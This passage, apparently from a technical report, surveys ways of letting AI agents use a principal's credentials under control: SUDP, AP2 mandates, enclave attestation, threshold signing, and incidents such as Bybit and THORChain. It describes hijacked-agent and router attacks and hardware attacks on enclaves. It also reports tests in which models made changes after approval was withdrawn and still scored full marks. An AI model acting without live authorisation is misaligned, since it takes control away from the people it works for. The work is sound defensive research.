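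A broker on a laptop also stops when Ana closes the lid. Ganesan's solution is to give the agent in the cloud a new credential with no more authority than the one on the laptop, instead of copying the laptop's key. A company that rents a vault should check whether the client registered with Google is the company or the vendor, because refresh tokens don't carry over to another client. The company can move its customers' tokens to another vendor only if the company is the client and the current vendor will export them.

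## Can the principal's approval bind the custodian too?

A broker's operator can use Ana's credentials at any time, because neither unlocking nor using them requires her approval. Some designs therefore encrypt the credential so that the custodian needs Ana's device to decrypt it. Others have the service refuse any request without her signature.

### The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, take the encryption route. They want an agent that nobody has to trust to be able to cause an operation its user approved, without gaining the power to cause further ones. They call this problem Agent Secret Use, and list four properties that any solution must have even if an attacker controls the agent and the network:

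- Verifiable authorisation: every use of the secret rests on an approval traceable to the principal.
- Operation binding: an approval for one action cannot authorise a different one.
- Bounded use: nothing happens more often, or later, than the principal agreed.
- Secrecy from the agent: an attacker who takes over the agent does not get the secret.

Three more properties concern attackers who reach the custodian itself:

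- Secrecy in storage: a thief who copies the custodian's stored data does not get the secret.
- Secrecy in memory: an attacker who reads the custodian's working memory during an operation does not get it either.
- Secrecy across rotations: material stolen in one period does not open what the custodian stores in another.

Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) provides six of the seven. The seventh, secrecy in memory, needs an enclave as well. Secrecy across rotations protects the account itself only if the service lets the custodian replace and cancel the old password or token.

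### How Ana would approve a €240 flight

Suppose the travel company becomes a SUDP custodian and stores Ana's airline login, with her card saved in the airline account. Ana first registers a passkey that supports PRF, an extra function SUDP requires. Given a random value called a salt, the passkey computes an output that nobody can compute without the passkey. Ana's phone turns this output into a wrapping key *W*. The custodian encrypts her credentials with a key *K*, encrypts *K* with *W*, and erases both keys.

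Its database contains the encrypted credentials, the encrypted *K*, the salt and the passkey's public key. A thief who copies all of it still can't read the password. Vercel's systems, by contrast, could decrypt what the company stored.

A booking goes through six steps:

1. The agent sends the custodian an exact description *o* of the operation: use Ana's airline login to book one seat to Lisbon on 14 May for €240, once, within ten minutes.
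2. The custodian creates a random value *r*, which works once and expires within minutes, and sends *o*, *r* and the salt to Ana's phone.
3. The phone displays *o*. If Ana agrees, she unlocks her passkey once. The passkey signs β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), and also computes the output from which the phone derives *W*. H is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. The label is a fixed text that marks the purpose of the signature.
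4. The phone sends *o*, *r*, the signature and *W* to the custodian, encrypted so that the agent can't read them even if it relays the message.
5. The custodian strikes *r* off its list, checks that the approval hasn't expired, recomputes β from the *o* it received, and verifies the signature.
6. The custodian uses *W* to recover *K*, decrypts the airline login, makes the booking and returns only the confirmation to the agent.

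If a hijacked agent changes the price to €290 after Ana has signed, the custodian computes a different β and the signature fails. If the agent resends the €240 approval, the custodian rejects it because *r* is no longer on the list. An attempt to buy a second ticket also fails, because Ana signed for one execution. The agent can ask for another approval, but that request goes to Ana's phone with a new *r*. If she mistakes it for a repeat of the first prompt and agrees, she buys two tickets. Yu and colleagues accept that their protocol carries out whatever the user signs, even if signing was a mistake.

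The description also has to include everything that affects what the airline does. Suppose the booking request contains only an offer number, which the airline uses to look up the fare. Ana's signature then covers the offer number but not the fare, and the €240 on her screen is only what the agent or the custodian claimed.

In tests, SUDP added 0.76 milliseconds to a request. The researchers simulated the passkey in software and left out the time a person takes to read and decide, which would be far longer.

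### What could a dishonest custodian still do?

The custodian has to see the password to use it, and a dishonest one could keep a copy. One key *K* protects everything in Ana's store, so when she approves the flight, the custodian also decrypts her mail token and any other credential there. The wrapping key *W* changes only when somebody changes the store's contents, which an ordinary booking doesn't do. A custodian that kept *W* after one approval could therefore open the store again next week without asking her. The airline wouldn't notice, because it still accepts the password and never receives Ana's signature.

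Yu and colleagues trust the custodian to check approvals and to use the secret only briefly, and they concede that code running inside the custodian can read everything during an operation. Their proofs, which no software has yet checked, assume that the custodian follows the protocol. SUDP therefore binds the agent and protects against a thief who has only the database, but it doesn't bind the custodian.

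It would still have reduced the damage in several of the breaches. For example, Composio's attackers could have collected credentials only from people who approved something during the intrusion or had a long-lasting approval still in effect. The protocol also allows each credential to be kept in a separate store, which would reduce the damage further because approving a flight would expose only the airline login.

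The protection can stop Ana from leaving with her credentials, because nobody can open the store if she loses every passkey she registered. She can reset an airline password, but a blockchain signing key would be gone for good. Yu and colleagues recommend registering a spare passkey, and warn that a master key held by the custodian would undo the database's protection.

### Letting the service check the signature

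To bind the custodian, somebody else has to check Ana's approval. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, has the shop and the businesses that process the payment do this. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the airline selling Ana's flight would first sign a statement of what it is selling and the price. The trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls, shows Ana the statement. She then signs two mandates, each containing the statement's hash. The checkout mandate goes to the airline. The payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the business that holds her card details, which releases a payment credential for this purchase. The payment processor checks that the credential matches the checkout. If the agent changes the price, the hash no longer matches what the airline signed.

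When Ana will be away, she signs limits on the purchase instead, such as one flight to Lisbon in May for under €300. These signed limits, called "open" mandates, name the agent's public key. The agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and the airline and credential provider check the signatures and the limits.

This scheme makes Ana's card safer, because the credential provider can't invent her approval and have the airline accept it. But the card still works at any shop that doesn't ask for a mandate. A more serious gap is that the specification lets verifiers accept mandates signed by an agent company on a trusted list instead of by the user. AP2's glossary describes such a company as one that verifiers may trust to construct mandates directly. If Ana's travel company were on the list, it could approve purchases in her name, and the airline would have to rely on the company's claim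 that she had seen them.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 and catalogued 48 threats, eight of which they rated high. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They assumed that nobody could forge a signature and looked at what happens before the signing. A merchant's catalogue or a compromised tool can steer the agent towards an unsuitable purchase, and the user then signs a valid mandate for it. On a marketplace, the user may approve a purchase from the marketplace while a seller she never sees sets the terms.

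The Agent Authenticator, proposed in November 2026, applies a similar idea to services in general. In Ganesan's design, Ana uses an ordinary passkey to sign a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions, an expiry date, and the actions that need fresh approval. A separate program, the authenticator, then signs each request with a key in secure hardware. The signed record includes the service's address, which the surrounding software takes from the live connection so that a misled model can't choose it. The record also includes a counter, and if the counter doesn't rise, the service treats the key as cloned and cancels it. If an action needs fresh approval, Ana's phone shows it to her and her passkey signs the hash of the record. The service checks both signatures before it issues a short-lived access token.

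| Design | Who signs | What the signature covers | Who checks it | What a dishonest custodian could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUDP | The principal's passkey | One exact operation and a fresh value | The custodian | Copy every credential that the approval unlocks |
| AP2, user present | The user, or an agent company on a trusted list | The merchant's signed checkout | The merchant, the credential provider and the payment processor | Approve purchases itself if it is on the list; use the card at shops that ask for no mandate |
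| AP2, user away | The user signs limits and the agent signs the purchase | The limits and the agent's key, then the checkout | The same businesses | Spend up to the limits if it controls the agent's key |
| Agent Authenticator | The principal signs the mandate and risky actions; the authenticator signs every request | The permitted actions, then each request | The service | Anything that the mandate allows without fresh approval |

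In principle, the Agent Authenticator restrains a custodian the most, since a dishonest one couldn't fake a fresh approval. But this protection works only with services that have adopted its checks. For other services, Ganesan's authenticator fetches an ordinary token instead, so an airline without the checks would again get no evidence of Ana's decision.

### What if the screen shows something else?

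People can't tell from a hash what operation it represents, so anyone who signs one relies on whatever displays the operation. In February 2025, thieves used genuine approvals to steal from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation. Bybit kept the funds in a wallet that needed at least three people's signatures, and its staff approved transfers through the website of Safe, a wallet provider. Safe could not sign for Bybit, but the signers relied on its website to see what they were signing.

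According to a forensic report quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025), on 19 February the attackers replaced a script on Safe's site with one aimed specifically at Bybit's wallet. The new script did nothing until Bybit's next transaction two days later, which was meant to be a routine transfer from offline storage. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said that the web address was Safe's own and that the page showed the correct destination, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. But the request the signers approved gave the attackers control of the wallet, as NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains. The attackers apparently got in through a Safe developer's computer, according to an interim report by the security firm Sygnia cited in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

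In the Bybit theft, three signatures gave no more protection than one because all the signers read the same falsified page. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they could also have checked the transaction on their hardware devices, but approved it without verifying the full details there.

The newer designs depend on the display just as much. Yu and colleagues assume that software Ana trusts shows her the operation completely and accurately. AP2 bans language models from the trusted surface, but Aviv and colleagues list accurate display as a separate requirement, since an ordinary program can also show the wrong thing. If the travel company's web page draws the approval request, a dishonest company could show €240 and have the passkey sign for a €2,400 booking. The usual passkey prompt would not expose this, because it names the website and not the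 flight. Ana is therefore safer if a business other than the custodian, such as her card issuer, provides the approval screen and builds it from the data she is about to sign.

### What if something changes after the approval?

An approval can also become outdated, or cover less than the action it lets through. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws, since fixed, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. Cursor, for example, showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts changed. For example, an OpenClaw user could approve running a script, and the approval still held after someone rewrote it.

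Agents don't reliably notice on their own when an approval or the conditions behind it change. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. Each model did 36 such runs with no signal, 36 with a notice of the change, and 36 with a tool for checking the current status.

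| Model | Unauthorised changes, no signal | With a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The figures exclude the Fable 5 runs that Anthropic's safety filter refused. A notice worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped much less, mainly because most models seldom used it after the change. Ordinary measures of success wouldn't reveal the problem. When Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change in three standard customer-service tasks, four of the models went ahead every time, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks.

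Santos-Grueiro's remedy is for the service to check the authorisation in the same indivisible step that makes the change. A single approval has to be valid in every respect at that moment. Suppose Ana approves a 9:00 flight, and the airline moves it to 6:00. The agent asks again, and Ana approves the new time but then cancels that approval. Her approval of the 9:00 flight is still live. If the service checked separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval matches the current departure time, both checks would pass, although Ana has no live approval for a 6:00 flight.

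The check is harder when one business records the approval and another makes the change. The approving business can then issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action. If Ana cancels, the booking may still go through until the reservation expires. A shorter reservation protects her better, but it is more likely to expire before a slow airline completes the booking.

AP2 covers part of this, because the airline compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and the mandate can carry an expiry date. In SUDP the custodian enforces the expiry, so if it books the flight an hour after Ana's approval has lapsed, the airline cannot tell.

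### How many approvals can one person give?

An agent that checks Lisbon fares and Ana's inbox every hour for a month uses her credentials about 1,400 times. She won't sign for each use, and if she tried, she would soon stop reading the prompts. A hijacked agent could exploit this by asking repeatedly. None of these designs comes with evidence from users about how carefully people read the prompts. Ganesan says the question needs user studies, and Yu and colleagues list the burden of approvals among the open problems.

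All three designs therefore let a principal approve a range of actions in advance. SUDP has standing grants, which permit unlimited uses of one kind until they expire, and it lets Ana sign for several operations at once, such as an outbound and a return flight. AP2 has open mandates, and the Agent Authenticator signs routine requests based on the mandate alone.

The limits then determine how much can go wrong. If Ana allows one Lisbon flight for under €300, an attacker who steers the agent can make her pay €299 for a seat she could have had for €240, and she loses €59. If she doesn't limit the number of flights, the attacker can book ten. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, but a hijacked agent would ignore that rule. Two airlines wouldn't know about each other's sales, so the credential provider, which sees both payments,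 has to keep count.

Standing permission also weakens SUDP's protection against the custodian. To act while Ana sleeps, the custodian has to keep her wrapping key for as long as the grant lasts. Yu and colleagues write that a stolen database is still useless in this case, but their proof assumes the thief gets only the encrypted store and not the record of live grants, which contains the wrapping key. A custodian that writes that record to disk next to the store loses this protection. A month-long grant to read mail also gives a dishonest custodian a month's access to everything else in the same store.

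A limit restrains the custodian only if another party enforces it, such as the airline, the card issuer or, for cryptocurrency, code on the blockchain. Where a service enforces limits, Ana can review only the exceptions. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe such a payment system, which their company sells, in *Provable Authority*. The agent pays on its own within set limits, but a person must approve the exact transaction when it involves a new payee, a changed destination, a larger amount or an irreversible payment. With this system, Ana would give standing permission for searching fares and reading the airline's messages, keep that grant in a separate store, and sign once for each ticket.

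## What does hardware attestation prove about a custodian?

A SUDP custodian still has to decrypt Ana's airline password to log in, and a dishonest one could keep a copy. One remedy is to decrypt the password in a hardware enclave, out of the operator's reach. But Ana can't see into the custodian's servers, so she needs evidence that the enclave exists and is running the right program. Remote attestation is meant to supply that evidence. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes it as a proof that the expected program is running, for someone who can't inspect the machine directly.

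### How does attestation work?

Suppose the travel company moves its token vault into an enclave. Before Ana's phone hands over her password, five things happen:

1. The company publishes the vault's source code, with a build recipe that always produces the same program image. Anyone can run the recipe and hash the result, which gives the expected measurement *m*₀.
2. When the server loads an image into the enclave, the hardware hashes that image and records the measurement *m*.
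3. Ana's phone opens an encrypted connection and sends a random value *n* that it has never used before.
4. The enclave passes *n* to the hardware, together with H(*c*), a hash of the certificate that identifies its end of the connection. The hardware signs *m*, *n* and H(*c*) with a key that traces back to the chip maker or the cloud company.
5. The phone verifies the signature and checks that *m* = *m*₀, that *n* is the value it sent, and that H(*c*) matches the connection it is using. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

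Each value prevents a particular attack. Without *n*, the company could replay an attestation that it recorded before changing the code. Without H(*c*), it could forward a genuine enclave's attestation to Ana but receive her password on an ordinary server. If nobody had read the source behind *m*₀, the signature would show only that some program is in the enclave, and that program might send every password to the company's owner.

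The program that checks the attestation matters as much as the enclave. If Ana checks the vault through the travel company's own app, a dishonest company can ship an app that skips the check and displays a green tick.

### A model router that can't read its traffic

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* applies this procedure to a model router. Its design, AEGIS, runs the part of the router that handles customers' text in an enclave on Amazon's Nitro system, and keeps logins, billing, account selection and stored provider keys on the operator's ordinary server. A small program on the customer's machine checks the enclave and releases nothing until the check succeeds.

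The customer's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave. To forward a request, the enclave asks the operator's server which account to use. The server returns a provider's name, the name of a routing rule and a provider key, but it can't supply a network address. The enclave looks up the address in a fixed list that is part of the measured image, so the operator can't send the text to its own machine. The enclave then forwards the request and returns the reply, both unchanged, and reports token counts for billing.

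The designers ran four attacks against an ordinary router and against AEGIS. The attacks rewrote a tool call, replaced a software package with a malicious lookalike, made such changes only when a chosen trigger appeared, and searched the traffic for secrets. All four worked on the ordinary router, and none worked on AEGIS. This follows from the design, because an operator who has only encrypted text has no readable text to rewrite or search. The result also depends on the enclave staying secure, because the designers excluded physical attacks and other leaks from the hardware.

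AEGIS protects each piece of a reply as it arrives. A coding agent may act on the first tool call in a reply before the rest has come in, so a signature over the finished reply would come too late to prevent that.

Speed is not much of an obstacle, since a call to a model takes about a second and AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. Relaying the request would have added 3.7 of those milliseconds even without an enclave. Larger requests took longer, at 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four.

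The operator still learns a good deal from outside the enclave:

- the length and timing of every request and reply
- which customer sent it, and to which provider
- how many tokens it used

The length and timing of encrypted traffic can reveal its text. Researchers have reconstructed parts of streamed replies from the sizes of the encrypted pieces, and a router's operator is better placed to do this than an eavesdropper elsewhere on the network, because every connection passes through its server. The enclave could pad the pieces to equal sizes, and the operator couldn't turn the padding off, but the prototype doesn't pad them.

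The text is also exposed at the provider's end of the connection. OpenRouter, one of the three services AEGIS connects to, is itself a model router and receives the text in readable form. The operator also owns the provider accounts, so if a provider lets account holders look up past requests, the operator could read what the enclave had hidden. The experiment in which Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key shows the danger, because it exposed strangers' sessions to the key's owner.

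### Who checks the code?

The usefulness of a matching measurement depends on how well the code was audited. AEGIS has a four-step procedure: audit, reproduce, pin and attest. The customer, or its coding agent, reads the source code that runs in the enclave. The customer then rebuilds the image and confirms that its measurement matches the one the operator signed. Next, the customer's software looks for the operator's release in a public append-only log and stores ("pins") the measurement. It then requires a fresh attestation with that measurement for each new session. The log makes it hard for the operator to show one customer a harmless version and another customer a different one.

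The audit is feasible because AEGIS's enclave code is only 851 lines long. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the nearest open-source competitor, which converts and bills requests inside its enclave. Changes to billing or login don't alter AEGIS's measurement, so customers need a new audit only when the enclave code changes.

To test whether ordinary coding agents can do the audit, the designers planted ten separate faults in the code. Claude Code found all ten and OpenAI's Codex found eight. One of the two that Codex missed was a mismatch in a request's destination, the type of fault a dishonest operator would want. Neither agent flagged the clean version.

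Ten faults are too few to establish much, since an agent that finds only 74% of such faults would still find all ten about one time in twenty. The designers call the test calibration evidence and don't claim that it replaces a human audit. An operator who wrote the code to deceive would also hide a fault better than someone planting one for a test. A customer whose coding agent normally works through the router must run the audit over a direct connection to a model provider, because a dishonest router could rewrite the verdict.

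### What a correct measurement leaves open

Attestation identifies the code a custodian is running, but doesn't show that the code is good for the principal. If the travel company's published program copies receipts from Ana's mailbox to sell them, the enclave will run that program as written, and every check on her phone will succeed. Attestation still helps her, because anyone can find the practice in the published source code, which was not possible with Unrollme.

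Settings can also lie outside the measurement. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a company that generates and uses customers' signing keys inside enclaves. Before signing, the enclave applies rules such as approved destinations and limits on value and on how often an agent may act. Customers like this because they can change these rules faster than rules on a blockchain. But if the program reads the rules as data, anyone allowed to edit them can raise a limit without changing the measurement. A principal therefore has to know who can edit the rules as well as which code is running.

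Each update to the code changes its measurement, so a careful customer audits the code again. Most customers won't, and AEGIS lets them accept any new measurement signed with a key they already trust. They are then trusting whoever holds that key, usually the custodian.

Unlike a router, a vault has to keep Ana's refresh token through a restart. It stores the token encrypted, and after the restart the new enclave needs the decryption key. In a common arrangement, a separate service releases that key to any enclave whose measurement is on an approved list. Someone who can edit the list can approve a program that prints every token. Ana's phone would not detect this, because it ran its check only when she handed the token over. An audit of a vault therefore has to cover the rule for releasing the key.

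The operator can also replace the vault's encrypted records with last week's copy, which is just as valid, even though it can't read them. If the vault counts how much of Ana's €300 the agent has spent, the old copy sets the count back. An approval that the vault had marked as used would become usable again until it expired. AEGIS avoids this by storing nothing between requests. A vault has to store data, so it needs a counter that the operator can't turn back, for example one kept at the service.

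### Attacks on the hardware itself

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks showing that someone with access to a server's memory could break the enclaves most cloud companies offer. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Published | Equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from Intel SGX on servers with older (DDR4) memory |
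| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Read and altered protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from Intel SGX and TDX on newer (DDR5) servers, and signing keys from AMD SEV-SNP |

All three attacks exploit the same weakness. Memory chips are outside the processor, so the processor encrypts what it writes to them. On servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used one to watch Intel's software sign an attestation. To sign, the software looks up entries in a table, and each lookup depends on a few bits of a secret number. They recorded how each entry looks when encrypted, saw which entries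 the software fetched, and used this to work out the secret number and then the signing key. Battering RAM's interposer instead makes two addresses lead to the same memory, so that the attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leak from one enclave, because its holder can sign a false statement about any program on any machine. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code without the enclave's protection. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. They also passed Nvidia's check for protected graphics processors by presenting an attestation from one in a different computer.

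This is a serious problem for custody because the custodian, which Ana wants the enclave to restrain, may own the server. It could buy one machine, extract its key, run the vault on ordinary servers and still pass every check on her phone. In the earlier example, the pooled tokens were worth up to $70 million, so the $1,000 for equipment would hardly deter the custodian.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel responded to the September attacks by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with physical access, and that anyone relying on an enclave should understand how its platform is physically protected. It recommended an integrity setting on newer processors as a further defence against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*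 (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a fix requires changing the processor's encryption hardware. Intel's older consumer chips resisted these attacks by varying the encryption on every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this in its server chips to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

Some operators of affected systems consider the danger limited. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain. Flashbots, one of the organisations behind BuilderNet, answered that the researchers had used a laboratory copy, and that the live system prevents such attacks by restricting where operators may run it. That reply is reasonable, but it means that users must rely on the physical security of the building instead of the chip.

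Physical security doesn't stop every attack either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan generation of server processors. These chips derive their attestation keys from a secret seed and firmware versions. The attack runs the attackers' code on the chip's security processor and reads out the seed, which lets them make an outdated machine appear updated.

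### Who owns the building?

Renting servers from a large cloud company separates the two dangers. The travel company would run the software without physical access to the memory, and the cloud company, which has that access, would have much less to gain from Ana's airline password. This works only if the attestation proves that the machine is in the cloud company's data centre. Otherwise the travel company could forge the attestation using a machine in its own possession.

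*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares what the three largest cloud companies offered when it was published. The post is by a developer at Ritual, a company that builds a blockchain on enclaves.

| Cloud | Does the attestation show where the machine is? | What the customer still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, for whole virtual machines | No. Someone could run Google's published firmware elsewhere and get an attestation that looks the same | The source code of the firmware |
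| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through a chain of Microsoft signatures | Whether the layer that Microsoft runs beneath the customer's system matches its published source |
| AWS Nitro | Yes, because only Amazon can sign one | Amazon's own conduct, since Nitro doesn't encrypt memory against someone inside Amazon |

Google was reportedly working to close the gap at the time, and it already offered a signed statement for a more restricted service. Intel had also published a way for any operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for this were not yet available.

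AEGIS runs on Nitro, so AEGIS's operator has no physical access to the hardware and can't forge Amazon's signature. The autumn attacks therefore don't give a dishonest router a way around the check. Customers must trust Amazon instead. Amazon's guards, cameras and reputation protect customers from a small custodian better than any promise the custodian could make, but they don't protect customers from Amazon itself.

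Enclaves also reduce what outsiders can force a custodian to hand over, because the custodian can't surrender text it can't read. According to the same post, a government could instead go to the cloud company and the chip maker, which together might have everything needed to open an enclave. The post describes the chip maker's half of this as speculation. Complying with an order to change the code would at least produce a new measurement, which alert customers could notice.

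### When the party being checked does the checking

In some products, "attestation" means a check that involves no special hardware. Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose a system in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* that lets one organisation check another's agent before accepting its request. The agent's home organisation records the approved model, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) in the agent's identity token. The receiving organisation compares that record with a report of what the agent is running.

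In a simulation with five agent models, the check stopped every attempt to swap the model, replace a tool or edit the system prompt. Without the defences, 0%, 81% and 27% of these attempts failed, respectively. The check is therefore useful against an intruder or a careless administrator who changes an agent without touching the software that reports on it.

The simulation provides little evidence about a dishonest organisation, because the comparison takes place within a single program and no hardware signs anything. Nguyen and Husain explain that a signature would have added nothing there, since no separate, untrusted party produced the measurement. In real use, such a party would produce it. A travel company could run a modified agent and report the approved hash, and a signature from the company's own key would only confirm that the company had reported it. The check also runs only once,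 when a request first enters the network, and doesn't cover other agents that the request reaches later. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that full attestation would also measure the program files and the machine they run on, and let a remote party verify the result.

### Credentials that only an enclave holds

The designs so far keep credentials from the custodian while the principal keeps some way to take them back. An experiment called tee_hee_he removed that second half on purpose. A team from Nous Research, which develops open AI models, and Flashbots' Teleport project wanted to prove that no human was writing the posts of an AI agent on X. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how they locked themselves out of the account:

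1. The enclave's software logged in to an email account that had no recovery options, and changed the password to a random one that never left the enclave.
2. It logged in to the X account, changed that password too, and made the email account the contact address.
3. It removed any phone number, disconnected every app and ended every open session, so that no earlier login or OAuth token still worked.
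4. It obtained a new OAuth token for posting, and the agent posted every 30 minutes.
5. The hardware signed an attestation that contained the name of the X account. The program was written to request this only after it had taken over the account.

The third step would be familiar to Salesloft's customers, because an old connection can keep working after the password changes. The enclave also created its own key for an Ethereum wallet.

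The developers no longer had to be trusted with the password, but other parties still had to be trusted in other ways. The language model ran outside the enclave and the team relied on OpenRouter to relay its answers, so a dishonest router could have written the posts. X could still suspend the account, and the email company could presumably have let someone back in. The enclave ran on TDX with a framework called dstack, and Chuang and colleagues later broke the protection of everything built on it. An operator with their equipment could therefore have faked the lockout while keeping the password.

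Seven days after launch, the software was to print the credentials to a log that the administrator could read. Until then, the team could intervene only by switching off the machine. That would have stopped the posts, but it would probably also have made the account inaccessible, because nobody outside the enclave knew the password.

Cryptographic proofs can replace part of the hardware's role, without changing who controls the machine. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent whose neural network is computed from its private key. The agent proves this link without revealing the key, and a blockchain rejects any step by a different network. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test version of the Solana blockchain. Its neural network has 416 parameters, far too few for a language model. Suzuki concedes that when one host keeps the key, that host's operator can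 still halt or seize the agent.

For Ana, an enclave that sets its own passwords would put an end to the copying that SUDP leaves possible. It could also shut her out along with the company. Switching off the server is the company's decision, not hers, and a timed release like tee_hee_he's would print her password where the company's administrators could read it. What she can still do depends on the credential:

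- Google will cancel a refresh token at her request, wherever the token is, so an enclave that holds one takes no power from her.
- She can reset an airline password that she has never seen, as long as the airline account is registered to a mailbox that only she controls. If the enclave runs the mailbox as well, as in tee_hee_he, she has no way back in.
- A private key for an ordinary blockchain account has no issuer to cancel it. If only the enclave has the key, she can't move the money without the enclave's cooperation, and if the machine fails without a backup, the money is lost.

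## Can authority be split so that no custodian can act alone?

An ordinary blockchain account has one private key, and whoever has it can empty the account. Locking the key in an enclave still leaves one machine with full power to spend. Blockchain wallets offer two ways to divide that power. In threshold signing, several parties each have a share of the key, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign. In a smart account, the principal keeps a master key and gives the agent a key with limits, and the blockchain rejects any payment that exceeds them.

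Suppose Ana keeps €10,000 in a euro stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value. She wants her agent to pay hotels and guides from it.

### How threshold signing works

A *t*-of-*n* scheme has *n* shares, and any *t* of them are enough to sign. In a 2-of-3 scheme, if the key is *s* and *a* is a random number, the shares are three points on the line *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax*, namely *s*₁ = *f*(1), *s*₂ = *f*(2) and *s*₃ = *f*(3). If *s* is 7 and *a* is 4, the shares are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them determine the line and therefore the key, for example 2*s*₁ − *s*₂ = 22 − 15 = 7. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can have any value of *s*. Real schemes use numbers of about 77 digits and work with remainders after division by a fixed prime.

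Nobody has to know *s* at the start. Each party can draw its own random line, send the others their points on it, and then add up the points it has. The sums are shares of a key that no one has computed.

The parties must also sign without assembling the key *s*. On some blockchains, such as Solana, a signature is essentially *z* = *k* + *cs*, where *k* is a secret random number used once and *c* is a public number that depends on the transaction. The first party chooses *k*₁ and computes *k*₁ + 2*cs*₁, and the second chooses *k*₂ and computes *k*₂ − *cs*₂. These add up to a valid signature with *k* = *k*₁ + *k*₂, and neither party sees the other's share.

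With threshold signing, the blockchain receives one ordinary signature. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* contrasts this with a multi-signature contract, such as the Safe wallet that Bybit used, where code on the chain counts separate signatures and anyone can look up who signed. Threshold signing works on any chain that accepts the type of signature, and it adds no fees. The parties can also change many of their rules without a transaction on the chain. Ana may not welcome that, because a custodian could relax a rule without leaving a public trace.

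### How much safer is a split key?

Suppose that, over some period, a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining any particular share, independently of the others. Stealing from a 2-of-3 wallet takes at least two shares, so the probability of theft is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or 0.725%, compared with 5% for a single key. Now add a 2% chance that one event exposes every share, for example because the same supplier wrote the software that all three parties run. The probability becomes

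0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.0271,

or about 2.7%. Nearly three quarters of that risk comes from the shared supplier. Requiring all three shares would cut the independent part to 0.0125%, but the total would still be just over 2%.

On 15 May 2026, a failure of this type emptied a vault at THORChain, a network for exchanging coins between blockchains. The validators, the computers that jointly run the network, control its vaults by threshold signing. Peterson (2026) reports that one dishonest validator out of more than 100 took about $10.7 million across at least nine blockchains. According to the security auditor QuillAudits, the validator joined the network, took part in routine signing for two days, and rebuilt the vault's whole private key from material that the signing process leaked.

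Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures are harder to split than Solana's because their formula multiplies two secrets. In THORChain's method, called GG20, the signers exchange encrypted messages with proofs that the messages are well formed. THORChain had automatic balance checks and an emergency halt, but it lost about $10 million before the network could respond. QuillAudits found that its signing software was three years behind on security releases and lacked some necessary checks. In its post-mortem, THORChain attributed the loss to three flaws, each minor by itself, and said that chains with a different signature scheme, including Solana, were never exposed.

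A threshold scheme can be mathematically sound and still be implemented incorrectly, as zkSecurity notes in *Announcing mpcsec.org*, which introduces a public catalogue of such mistakes. Spreading the shares over a hundred companies gives little protection if they all run the same faulty code.

### Giving the agent a lesser key

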